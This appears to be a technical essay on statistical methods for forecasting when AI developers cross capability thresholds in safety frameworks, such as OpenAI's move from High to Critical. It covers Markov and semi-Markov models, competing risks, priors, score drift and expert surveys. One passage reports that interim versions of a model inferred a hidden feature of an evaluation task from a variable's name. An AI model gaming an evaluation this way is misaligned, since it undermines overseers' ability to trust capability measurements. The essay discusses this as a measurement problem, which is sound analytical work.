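They drop out because of the *Markov assumption* that the next move depends only on the present state, not on how or when the developer reached it. In *The Challenge of Time-to-Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026) explain that, under this assumption, a hospital patient's transition rate cannot depend on which states the patient was in before, how many there were, or when the patient entered the current one. For AI developers, the assumption means that a company that moved from below High to High in two months has the same prospects as one that took three years, and a company newly at High has the same prospects as one that has been there for sixteen months.

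At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had been at High in biology for sixteen months and at High in self-improvement for about two weeks. If the rates from High to Critical were equal in the two domains, a Markov model would give both the same chance of reaching Critical within a year.

Researchers can test the assumption when they have enough data. Putter and colleagues studied 2,204 bone marrow transplant patients. In 1,169 of them, platelets (blood cells that help with clotting) returned to normal levels, and 383 of those patients later relapsed or died. To see whether the timing of the recovery mattered, Putter and colleagues added it to the model as a variable. They found no clear effect, but the standard error was twice the size of the estimate. Even 383 events were therefore too few to rule out quite a large effect, and AI forecasters have only one completed sojourn to work with.

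In a *semi-Markov model*, the rate of leaving a state can depend on how long the developer has been in it. Medical statisticians call this resetting the clock on entry to each state. The alternative is to keep the clock running from the beginning, which is closer to letting rates change with the calendar date.

One way to build a semi-Markov model is to divide a state into hidden phases, as Jackson (2025) explains in *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data*. A patient enters the state in the first phase, and from each phase either continues to the next or leaves the state. Every phase has constant rates, so the matrix calculation still applies, but an observer can see only the state. Suppose that High has two phases, and that the invented developer has to complete both and leaves each at a rate of 1 a year. The average time at High is still two years. But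 a developer that has just arrived can't reach Critical until it has finished the first phase, so its chance of moving to Critical starts low and rises the longer it stays at High.

The chance of reaching Critical soon could also fall the longer a developer stays at High. For example, there might be two equally common kinds of developer, one that takes six months on average to go from High to Critical and one that takes three and a half years. Each kind has a constant rate, but the forecaster doesn't know which kind this developer is. The longer it stays at High, the more likely it is to be the slow kind.

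| Model of the time at High (average two years in every case) | Chance of Critical in the first year at High | Chance in the second year, if still at High |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Two phases | 26.4% | 44.8% |
| Fast or slow developer | 55.7% | 34.3% |

These examples are all invented, and all have the same average wait. They differ by a factor of two in the chance of reaching Critical in the first year, and they differ in whether a long wait makes Critical more or less likely to come soon. The choice also affects forecasts made before High is reached. With two phases, the chance of going from below High to Critical within a year falls from 13.1 percent to 6.7 percent.

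Both patterns are plausible. A lab that has just reached High may need another large training run before it can get much further, which favours phases. But a long stay at High may mean that the remaining abilities are hard to train, or that the company wrote a very demanding definition of Critical, so sixteen months without a crossing in biology is a reason to lower the estimated rate. The estimate can fall even if the true rate is constant, because the forecaster doesn't know the true rate. This effect should therefore appear in almost any forecast of capability levels that accounts for that uncertainty.

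Another remedy, suggested by Schmeller and colleagues, is to add states until the Markov assumption is more believable. In a trial of care for heart failure, some patients returned to hospital many times, one of them 27 times. Patients who have been in hospital before may have a higher risk of going back, so Schmeller and colleagues give each successive stay at home its own state and rates. A forecaster could similarly split High in two, with a new state that begins when the developer says it can't rule out Critical. OpenAI's August warning about GPT-6 Astra would have marked entry into that state, where a developer has a much higher rate of reaching Critical than one that has just arrived at High.

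But every new state adds at least one more rate that the forecaster has to estimate. Even two phases require three numbers in their general form, according to Jackson's 2025 paper, which also reports that users of the msm package commonly fit models with more parameters than their data can support. For capability levels, the extra numbers would have to come almost entirely from judgement. A constant rate is probably the sensible default for now, provided the forecaster also tries a version with phases and reports how much the forecast changes.

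### When development may halt

So far, the invented developer always reaches Critical given enough time. A real developer might stop first because a government forbids further development, the company runs out of money, or its managers decide that the next model is too dangerous to train. Statisticians call such an event a *competing risk* because it prevents the event of interest.

The illness-death model is the standard way to include an intermediate state. In its simplest form, a person is healthy, ill or dead, and can die either from illness or directly from health. Here, the healthy state corresponds to capability below High, illness to High, and death to a halt in development, which can happen at either level. Critical has to be added as a fourth state, which gives a second way out of High. *Basic parametric analysis for a multi-state model in hospital epidemiology* (von Cube, Schumacher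 and Wolkewitz, 2017) works out the formulas for a hospital version, in which patients either die or go home, with or without first catching an infection.

If we add an invented halt rate of 0.2 a year at both levels and assume that a halt is permanent, the developer leaves level 0 at a total rate of 1.0 a year and level 1 at a total rate of 0.7 a year.

| Horizon | At Critical, if halts are impossible | At Critical, if halts are possible | Halted before Critical |
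|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.1% | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| 2 years | 35.5% | 28.2% | 28.6% |
| 3 years | 55.6% | 40.5% | 35.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 57.1% | 42.9% |

The figures in the last row can be calculated without exponentials. The developer moves to High with probability 0.8/1.0 when it leaves level 0, and to Critical with probability 0.5/0.7 when it leaves High. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 57.1 percent.

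The one-step formula fails here even for a developer already at High. Applied separately to each rate, it gives a 39.3 percent chance of reaching Critical within a year and an 18.1 percent chance of a halt. The correct figures are 36.0 and 14.4 percent, because whichever event comes first rules out the other. Jones and colleagues write that this formula is always wrong when there are competing risks.

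A related mistake is to treat a permanently halted developer as censored. *Censoring* means knowing only that an event fell between two dates, or had not happened by the last observation. A developer still at High when the study ends is censored and may well reach Critical later, but a permanently halted one never will. Putter and colleagues show how much this can matter with data on 329 men with HIV, recording whether AIDS or a more aggressive form of the virus came first. Counting each event as censoring for the other gave 13-year probabilities of 56.7 percent for AIDS and 49.6 percent for the aggressive form. These add up to more than 100 percent, which is impossible because only one of the two can come first. The correct calculation gave 40.8 and 37.5 percent.

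The same mistake with the invented developer would put the three-year chance of Critical at 55.6 percent, not 40.5. The higher number is useful to a government deciding whether to impose a halt, because it is the chance of reaching Critical without one. A developer budgeting for safeguards needs the forecast that includes the chance of stopping.

But the 55.6 percent is right for the government only if halts are unrelated to how close the developer is to Critical, and Putter and colleagues explain that this cannot be tested with data on which event came first. It seems unlikely for AI, since OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra just after it found that the model might be Critical. If companies mostly stop when they are near the threshold, the developers that carry on are disproportionately those with further to go, so their record will make Critical look more distant than it would be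 without halts.

A permanent halt is also an extreme case. Most of the proposals Gan reviews would slow development or pause it temporarily. One comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks the closest rival would take roughly twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan infers that a regulator could delay development by about a year. A slowdown would lower the rates in Q without adding a new exit. A temporary pause needs a rate of returning to work and two paused states, one for each level. Under the Markov assumption, a single paused state would not record whether the developer had stopped below High or at High, and so where it should restart.

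## Estimating rates from a handful of crossings

The rates of 0.8 and 0.5 a year in the running example are invented. In practice, a forecaster would estimate a rate by dividing the number of crossings by the *time at risk*, which is the total time developers have spent in the state where the crossing could happen. If ten developers spent a combined twenty years at High and eight of them reached Critical, the estimated rate from High to Critical would be 0.4 a year. The twenty years include the time spent at High by the two developers that never crossed.

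### One crossing in 208 days

OpenAI has crossed from High to Critical in cybersecurity once. Fortune (2026) reports that on 5 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September. It therefore spent 208 days, or 0.57 years, at High, and one crossing divided by 0.57 years gives a rate of 1.76 a year. At that rate, a developer that has just reached High has an 83 percent chance of reaching Critical within a year.

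A single crossing after 208 days leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.04 to 6.5 a year. At the low end of that interval, a crossing within 208 days would have only about a 2.5 percent chance, and at the high end, a wait of at least 208 days would be equally unlikely. Across the interval, the average stay at High ranges from 22 years down to eight weeks, and the chance of reaching Critical within a year ranges from 4 percent to more than 99 percent.

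This interval accounts only for random variation in a single waiting time. It assumes that the rate is constant and that both dates are correct, but the starting date is doubtful. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* reports that OpenAI treats the model as High but has no definitive evidence that it reaches the threshold. If a later model was the first to reach it, the time spent at High was shorter and the estimated rate should be higher.

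The earlier step, from below High to High, has a different problem, because the observation period has no clear start. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, and counting from then gives one crossing in 26 months, or about 0.5 a year. Counting from the revised text of April 2025 gives about 1.2 a year. OpenAI's models were also below High for years before the company had a framework, and including those years would lower the rate below 0.5. Medical studies usually avoid this problem by counting from a diagnosis or an operation.

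### Adding the time spent in biology

Cybersecurity is the only domain in which the crossing happened, so using its record alone biases the estimated rate upwards, much as including only patients who had died would bias a survival study.

OpenAI has treated its models as High in biology since 17 July 2025. By the end of November 2026, 501 days had passed without the models reaching Critical. Adding these to the 208 days in cybersecurity gives one crossing in 709 days, or about 0.5 a year. This lowers the estimated chance of reaching Critical within a year of reaching High from 83 to 40 percent. Self-improvement has been at High only since 17 November, so including it adds just 13 days and hardly changes the result.

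The pooled rate is close to the invented 0.5, but this does not support the example, because the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 2.9 a year.

Pooling assumes that the move from High to Critical has the same rate in both domains. The record is compatible with this assumption. At a shared rate of 0.5 a year, a crossing as fast as the one in cybersecurity has about a one in four chance, and a stay at High as long as the one in biology has about a one in two chance. But the record is also compatible with very different rates, and there are reasons to expect them. A model can test an exploit within minutes, while many questions in biology need a laboratory. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, says that the recent speed-up in its data may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, because those are harder to train on.

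Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each domain its own rate but assumes the rates are similar. It works well with dozens of hospitals or schools, because there are enough of them to estimate how much their rates differ. With two domains and one crossing, the forecaster would have to guess how similar the rates are.

### Why three companies may count as one

Pooling crossings across companies may provide more data, at least for thresholds that mean roughly the same thing. This works best if the companies are independent, so that each company's crossing is separate evidence about the rate.

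AI companies are unlikely to be independent in this sense. They train on similar chips, hire from one another and read the same papers, and when one finds a better training method, the others often adopt something like it within months. This happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the best available models to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and leading companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning (training by reward). If a shared advance like that carried three companies past a threshold in the same quarter, a forecaster would record three crossings with largely the same cause.

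Suppose three hypothetical companies spend a combined six years at High and all three reach Critical. The estimated rate is 0.5 a year, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.5 if the companies cross independently. If they always cross together, the data provide no more information than one crossing in two years, so the estimate is still 0.5 but the interval widens to about 0.01 to 2.8. Real companies probably fall somewhere between these two cases, but there have been too few crossings to measure how strongly their timing is correlated.

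Some indirect evidence suggests that companies stay close together. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capabilities for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. This evidence is weak, because leads would also get shorter if every company released models more often.

Dependence between companies also makes industry-wide forecasts riskier than they look. A shared advance could bring several companies to Critical at once, so a government that planned for one crossing at a time might have to respond to three together.

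### Crossings that fall between evaluations

So far, the calculation treats 1 September as the date of the crossing, but that is the date of the declaration. Developers learn a model's level when they test it, so the crossing may have happened at any time since the last test that the developer's best model clearly failed. This crossing is therefore censored, as is the unfinished stay in biology.

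Statisticians handle both cases with a *likelihood*, which measures how probable the observed record would be for each possible value of the rate. The best estimate is the rate that makes the record most probable. Each stay contributes one factor, which depends on what the forecaster knows about it:

| What the forecaster knows | Factor in the likelihood, for a constant rate r |
|---|---|
| The crossing came after exactly t years | r·exp(−rt) |
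| No crossing had come after t years | exp(−rt) |
| The crossing came between a and b years | exp(−ra) − exp(−rb) |

The basic estimator follows from the first two rows. Multiplying the factor for cybersecurity by the factor for biology gives r·exp(−1.94r), where 1.94 is the total time at risk in years. That expression is largest when r is 1/1.94, or about 0.5.

The last row covers a crossing between evaluations. On 7 August, 183 days after the stay at High began, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If the crossing came between that day and 1 September, the best estimate of the rate for cybersecurity alone rises from 1.76 to 1.87 a year, a trivial change compared with an interval of 0.04 to 6.5.

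But Astra may already have met the threshold before the August tests. The last model that OpenAI had clearly placed at High was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the crossing could have happened at any time after Sol's assessment. If that assessment had come halfway through the 208 days (an invented date), the best estimate would be 2.4 a year. If OpenAI had run no tests between February and September, the factor would be 1 − exp(−0.57r), which keeps growing as r grows, because the record would fit a crossing however early in that period it happened. Two consecutive observations of a single developer, first at High and then at Critical, therefore give no best estimate of the rate and no upper limit on it.

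The start of the stay at High is also uncertain. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.2-Codex as below High in cybersecurity and said it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". When both the start and the end are uncertain, the forecaster can't treat the stay at High separately and needs the full transition matrix. In the running invented example, a developer seen below High and then, a year later, at Critical contributes a factor of 0.131 to the likelihood, which is the top right entry of the one-year matrix. Jackson's msm package estimates rates for medical data this way, multiplying one such entry for each pair of consecutive visits.

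These methods assume that the timing of tests doesn't depend on the developer's state. That is reasonable for a patient with an annual appointment, but less so for OpenAI, which ran additional evaluations on Astra because the early results were strong. Developers also tend to test when they have a new model, which is when a crossing is most likely.

### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a *prior*, a range of plausible rates held before looking at the record, and updates it with the data. If the rate is constant, a gamma distribution is a convenient prior because it works like an imaginary earlier record. If the prior is equivalent to two crossings in four years, the forecaster adds the one observed crossing and the 1.94 years of observation. The new estimate is three crossings in 5.94 years, or about 0.5 a year.

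The table compares three invented forecasters. Each forecaster's prior carries as much weight as two observed crossings, but the forecasters disagree about how long those two crossings took.

| Prior | Chance of crossing within a year, before the record | Estimated rate after the record | Chance of crossing within a year, after the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crossings in 20 years | 9.3% | 0.14 a year | 12.5% |
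| 2 crossings in 4 years | 36.0% | 0.50 a year | 37.3% |
| 2 crossings in 1 year | 75.0% | 1.02 a year | 58.4% |

Even after using all of OpenAI's record in cybersecurity and biology, the most worried forecaster gives a chance nearly five times as high as the least worried one does. With ten real crossings at the same pace, their estimated rates would range only from 0.30 to 0.59 a year.

A prior meant to be neutral doesn't avoid the problem. Treating every rate as equally plausible gives an average estimate of 3.5 a year from the cybersecurity record alone, while treating every *order of magnitude* as equally plausible gives 1.76. Both priors are standard, and with a hundred crossings their estimates would differ by about one percent.

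I would therefore read any published rate for these levels as mainly reflecting its author's prior, though it can still be useful. In practice, that prior comes from expert judgement, which the next section discusses.

### What the public record supports

Nobody appears to have published a multi-state model fitted to the levels in a safety framework. *SafetyDrift* (2026) is the nearest work, and it uses a similar method to model individual runs of AI agents. Its Markov chain has five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent in the safe state has a 54 percent chance of staying there after its next step, and an agent one level above safe has a 13 percent chance of jumping straight to a violation. These estimates come from 2,375 transitions in 285 runs. Agents take many steps an hour, so a researcher can collect more transitions whenever the estimates are too rough, but a forecaster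 of capability levels has to wait for companies to train new models.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast capability milestones from the public record, but found further gaps in the data and ended up auditing it. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. Costa wanted to relate progress to the computing power used in training, and measured ability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

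Only 7 of the 62 systems had figures for both training compute and time horizon. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, because the companies with the strongest models mostly don't disclose it. The 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, all had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Statisticians can sometimes fill in missing values, but doing so is less reliable here because the gaps follow company policy, so the systems with missing values probably differ from the others.

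Most of the existing data come from METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of 71 quantitative results (73.2 percent). Costa notes that these observations are valuable but are not 52 independent replications, since any flaw in METR's tasks would affect all of them.

Even METR's own time-horizon scale has changed. For seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If a forecaster joined the two series without adjusting them, some of the apparent growth would come from the change of test. Seven systems are also too few to estimate the adjustment precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10 percent distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions.

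Costa concludes that the intended analysis "could not be identified without strong additional assumptions". In statistics, a quantity is *identified* if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. Here, then, adding more systems with the same pattern of gaps would not help much.

The estimates above divide crossings by time at risk, which doesn't require data on compute or time horizons, so Costa's finding doesn't directly affect them. But it limits the obvious improvement of letting the rate depend on how fast compute or ability is growing. The sample also includes only some systems and only public data. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they used and have far more test results, so they could probably fit a better model of their own progress than any outsider could.

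### A score that drifts towards a line

The main alternative to a multi-state model keeps the continuous score and forecasts the crossing, the moment the score first reaches a chosen threshold. The score rises at an average speed, the *drift*, with random ups and downs around it, the *volatility*.

Take an invented developer whose best model is 6 points below the line, with a drift of 8 points a year and a volatility of 4. A volatility of 4 means that after one year the score will typically be about 4 points above or below where the drift alone would have taken it. The average time to reach the line is the distance divided by the drift:

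6 / 8 = 0.75 years.

The standard deviation of that time is √(distance × volatility² / drift³) = √(6 × 16 / 512), or 0.43 years. A constant-rate step with the same average wait has a rate of 1.33 a year and a standard deviation of 0.75 years, because the standard deviation of a constant-rate wait always equals its average.

| Time from now | Chance that the score has reached the line | Chance that a constant-rate step has happened |
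|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| 6 months | 32.2% | 48.7% |
| 12 months | 78.5% | 73.6% |
| 18 months | 93.8% | 86.5% |

The two models give the same average time to crossing, but the constant-rate model gives a probability of crossing within three months that is eight times higher. A score that is 6 points short of the threshold and gains about 2 points a quarter is unlikely to cross within the first quarter. The constant-rate model ignores that distance and assigns the same chance of crossing to every week until the crossing happens. For a developer whose safeguards take three months to build, the choice of model matters more than almost any plausible error in the average.

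The score also lets the forecaster learn between crossings. If the score rises by 4 points in three months, 2 points remain and the expected wait falls to three months. If the score doesn't move, the expected wait is still nine months. With a known constant crossing rate, the expected wait is nine months in both cases. In 2025, OpenAI's capture-the-flag results rose from 27 to 76 percent while the company stayed below High. A forecaster can use this sort of information only through the score.

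The drift in this model also has to be estimated from data. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on it grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. If the example's drift of 8 points followed such an acceleration, the earlier drift would have been about 4.2 points. A forecaster still using the earlier drift would expect to wait 17 months instead of 9.

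The shape of the trend is also disputed. METR has described time horizons as growing exponentially, doubling about every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, and its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The comparison is not quite fair, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, and an S-shaped curve has an extra parameter to adjust. Their data also include no models released after November 2025. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a better one. They are convincing on that point, because the same 15 results can be fitted with an exponential, which eventually crosses any threshold, or with an S-shaped curve, which may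 level off before reaching a high one.

### Where to draw the line

A score forecast is only as useful as the threshold score it is compared with, and safety frameworks mostly don't set one. OpenAI defines its Critical level in biology in words, with a condition about helping experts develop novel threats. To test for it, the company uses proxy tasks and gives each an "indicative threshold". In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI writes that setting this threshold "is difficult" for three of its four current tests. It based the values on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline for one test.

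Three of the tests have scores for both Astra and its predecessor:

| What the model has to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (best result) | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral vector package | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which receptors allow a virus into a cell | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If each new model gained as much as Astra did, scores would reach the threshold on the protein test after two more models, on the receptor test after fifteen, and never on the packaging test. Two models are far too few to estimate a drift. Even with better data, a forecaster would have to decide which test represents Critical, or how to combine the tests, and OpenAI says that it expects to change both its methods and its thresholds. It has already retired two of the three tests it used before. On one of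 those, Astra scored zero where Sol had scored 7.6 percent, and OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model could infer a hidden feature of the task from a variable's name.

Scoring rules can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge for the High level, Astra scored 63 percent, below the threshold of 80. It lost many of those points by refusing to answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90.

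A general index such as Epoch's removes the need to choose between tests, but the uncertainty in its scores is large compared with the distances being measured. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That interval is wider than the 6-point gap in the worked case. If the developer's score were uncertain by the same amount, the distance to the threshold could be from 1.6 to 8.5 points, and the expected wait from ten weeks to nearly thirteen months.

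A deeper objection is that points don't measure distance. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ, in which a gain from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as a gain from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. If the score has a stable relation to the danger, this is less of a problem for forecasting when the threshold will be reached. It matters a lot for estimating the drift, because a rate of "8 points a year" depends on the scale as much as on the models.

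Some proposals would define the threshold by a number. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company's Critical level for self-improvement, which can be reached through a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. According to the critique, OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or how many months "several" means, and the test would trigger only after about three years' worth of progress. It proposes halting instead when METR's time horizon passes two months. That threshold would suit a score forecast very well, but this does not show that self-improvement becomes dangerous at a two-month horizon. Tying a halt to one organisation's test would also deepen the dependence on METR that Costa found.

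Anterola and colleagues keep the idea of acceleration but define it exactly. They compare a company's models on a capability score, divide each gain by the time it took, and count the threshold as crossed when this rate is at least five times a baseline. The two models must be at least three months apart, so that one quick release can't trigger the threshold. If a company releases models more often, they compare the new model with one older than its immediate predecessor. This would apply to OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

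This threshold is defined by the speed of progress, and a model with constant drift is almost useless for forecasting it. In the worked case, a fivefold speed would mean gaining 10 points in three months. The expected gain is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, so the chance under the model is about 3 in 100,000. Anyone who takes the threshold seriously believes that the drift may change, and has to forecast that change.

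### A backtest from electronics

AI has too few crossings to show which kind of forecast works, but other technologies have longer records. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked 204 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They counted an advance whenever the leading edge of a capability improved by more than about 26 percent between one observed year and the next. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted their models only to data from earlier years and predicted which capabilities would advance that year.

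Each model made predictions for 2,393 cases, 262 of which turned out to be advances. The simpler model used four facts about the capability's own history, including its recent gains and the time since its last advance. The larger one added twenty indicators of the wider market, such as competition between manufacturers and the range of products on sale.

The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. They also made the forecasts overconfident. When the larger model gave an advance a 30 to 40 percent chance, it happened only 10 percent of the time, though there were just 40 such predictions.

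The simpler model wasn't good either. M'Hamdi and Jeong report that its Brier score was 0.0980. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every capability a 10.9 percent chance every year would have scored 0.0975. Nobody could have known that exact rate in advance, but a plain average rate would have been hard to improve on.

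The 109 complete waits between advances give mixed evidence on whether rates are constant. An advance was somewhat more likely soon after the previous one, which a constant rate would not produce, but this pattern was no longer distinguishable from chance after allowing for slow changes in the rate over the years.

The backtest also raises a problem for the drifting score. In a closer study of 29 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that, on average, 79 percent of the improvement over three years came in the first year of an advance. If AI progress comes in similar jumps, a score can be well below the threshold at one release and above it at the next, and the estimate of 3.6 percent at three months would be too low. Memory chips may progress differently from AI models, and yearly catalogue data may make progress look more sudden than it was. But AI scores also change in steps, with each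 new model.

A forecaster could combine the two approaches by letting the transition rate rise as the score approaches the threshold. This adds only one parameter, the strength of the effect. But in electronics, twenty extra indicators weren't useful even with data on 262 advances. With a single crossing from High to Critical, the estimate of even one extra parameter would depend almost entirely on the prior.

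## Asking experts for transition rates

When an estimated rate depends so much on the prior, experts in the field are the obvious source for that prior. Few of them think in transition rates, so a forecaster has to ask about something more familiar and derive the rate from their answers. In surveys about AI, the choice of question has changed the answer by a factor of two.

### Dates, probabilities and rates

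Suppose a developer has just reached High, and a forecaster wants an expert's view of the step to Critical. There are three natural questions:

- By what date is there a 50 percent chance that the developer reaches Critical?
- What is the chance that it reaches Critical within a year?
- While it is still at High, at what rate per year does it cross?

If the transition rate is constant, an expert's answer for the rate, the median wait or the chance of a transition within one year determines the other two. For example, a hypothetical rate of 0.5 a year is equivalent to a median wait of 1.39 years, or a 39.3 percent chance of a transition within one year.

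The third question is the easiest to misunderstand, although it looks the most direct. An expert who says "0.5 a year" may well mean a 50 percent chance within the year, which is a rate of 0.69. It is safer to ask how many of 100 developers that reached High today would reach Critical in the next three months. An answer of 12 gives a rate of 0.51 a year. The forecaster can then ask the same question about 100 developers that have already spent a year at High. If the answer is still 12, the expert believes the rate is roughly constant. If it is 20, the rate has risen to 0.89, and a Markov model with constant rates does not match the expert's beliefs.

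Probabilities by a fixed date are the easiest to score, because on that date the event has either happened or not. Predicted dates are harder to score, and they are a problem when an expert thinks the event may never happen. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an early survey, with answers starting from 2012, in which respondents gave years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI or ticked a box marked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for a 50 percent chance was 2081, because a few very late years raise a mean. A mean also cannot include answers of "never".

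The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a better format. It first asked its panel for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then for the year this would happen, if it does. The median expert answered 80 percent to the first question and, for the second, gave a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. For someone who held exactly those views, the overall chance would be only 40 percent by 2050 and would reach 50 percent in about 2057. If the format were applied to capability levels, the first question would capture the chance that development halts for good.

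### Why the question should be conditional

An expert who forecasts when a developer now below High will reach Critical has to combine two steps, and even a perfect set of these forecasts wouldn't be enough to identify the slower step. This is because the two-step formula gives the same result when the rates are swapped. In the running invented example, 0.8 a year followed by 0.5 gives the same chance of reaching Critical by any date as 0.5 followed by 0.8. The order matters once the developer reaches High, because its chance of reaching Critical in the next year is then 39.3 percent in the first case and 55.1 percent in the second.

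Asking experts two separate questions avoids this. The first is when the developer will reach High. The second is when it would reach Critical if it declared High today. Each answer supplies one rate in the model.

Researchers already ask conditional questions about AI, mostly for purposes other than estimating transition rates. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted what would follow from several hypothetical test results. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* describes a survey in which biologists' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*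 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditional questions because officials want to know how their own decisions would change a forecast.

However, the condition can give the expert unwanted information. If an expert expected High in 2028, supposing that it came today implies that progress is faster than they thought, so they may raise the rate for the next step too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a similar example from politics. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy given that the party wins doesn't isolate the party's effect on it. To check for this problem, the forecaster can ask the question twice, once supposing that the developer declares High today and once supposing that it does so in two years. If the answers differ a lot, the rate depends on more than the present level.

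The wording also has to distinguish crossing a threshold from declaring that it has been crossed, and specify whether a precautionary declaration counts. Conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition comes true, so it takes a long time to learn who is good at them.

### From two answers to a rate

Suppose an expert gives a 50 percent chance that the developer will reach Critical within 1.5 years of reaching High, and a 90 percent chance within 3 years. A 50 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.693, so the first answer alone gives a constant rate of 0.693 / 1.5, or 0.46 a year. At that rate, the chance would reach 90 percent after about 5 years rather than the expert's 3.

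The expert's two answers imply that the transition rate rises over time. The expert estimates that half of such developers are still at High after 18 months and a tenth after three years. Four in five of those remaining at 18 months would therefore have to leave High in the next 18 months, whereas only half would at a constant rate.

The Weibull distribution is a common way to represent a changing rate. Its cumulative hazard is (t/λ)^k, where the scale λ is a length of time and the shape k is 1 for a constant rate, more than 1 for a rising rate and less than 1 for a falling one. A 50 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.693, and a 90 percent chance to 2.303, which is 3.32 times as large. The time doubles between the two answers, from eighteen months to three years, so 2^k must equal 3.32. This gives a k of about 1.7 and a scale of 1.85 years. The rate is then about 0.36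 a year after six months at High, 0.80 after eighteen months and 1.33 after three years.

| Time since reaching High | Chance of Critical, constant rate from the first answer | Chance of Critical, rising rate from both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 year | 37.0% | 29.1% |
| 18 months | 50% | 50% |
| 3 years | 75% | 90% |

A forecaster who collected only the median would double the chance of a crossing in the first six months.

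The forecaster can't tell from the two dates why the rate rises. The expert may think that each developer has to finish some work at High before it can go further, or that AI progress as a whole is speeding up. These explanations lead to different models, so the forecaster has to ask which one the expert has in mind. The dates do rule out one common view. An expert who thought the developer's rate was constant, but was unsure whether it was fast or slow, would put the 90 percent date later than 5 years.

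Two answers always fit some Weibull curve, so checking the curve requires a third. This curve gives a 10 percent chance by about six months and 29 percent by one year. If the expert puts the 10 percent point at one year, the curve doesn't match the expert's view.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers for three pairs of years and probabilities and fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always match all three answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked the individual fits and found that some barely reflected one of the answers. One respondent had given a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski recommends either a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0 and 100 percent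 more heavily or a flexible curve that passes through all three points. Neither changed the survey's overall result much, since most of the fits were acceptable. A forecaster with five experts can't assume that bad fits will matter so little, and should at least plot each curve against the expert's answers.

### Medians do not add

Adding the median times for each step does not generally give the median time for the whole sequence. In the invented example, the median wait is 0.87 years from below High to High and 1.39 years from High to Critical. These add up to about 2.25 years, but the median time to Critical is 2.70 years. The chance of reaching Critical by 2.25 years is only 41 percent.

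The average waits for successive steps add up to the average total wait, but this doesn't hold for medians, because a wait at a constant rate can't be shorter than zero and can be very long. A developer that gets through one step quickly saves a few months at most, while one that gets stuck can lose years.

| | Below High to High | High to Critical | Sum of the two | Correct time to Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
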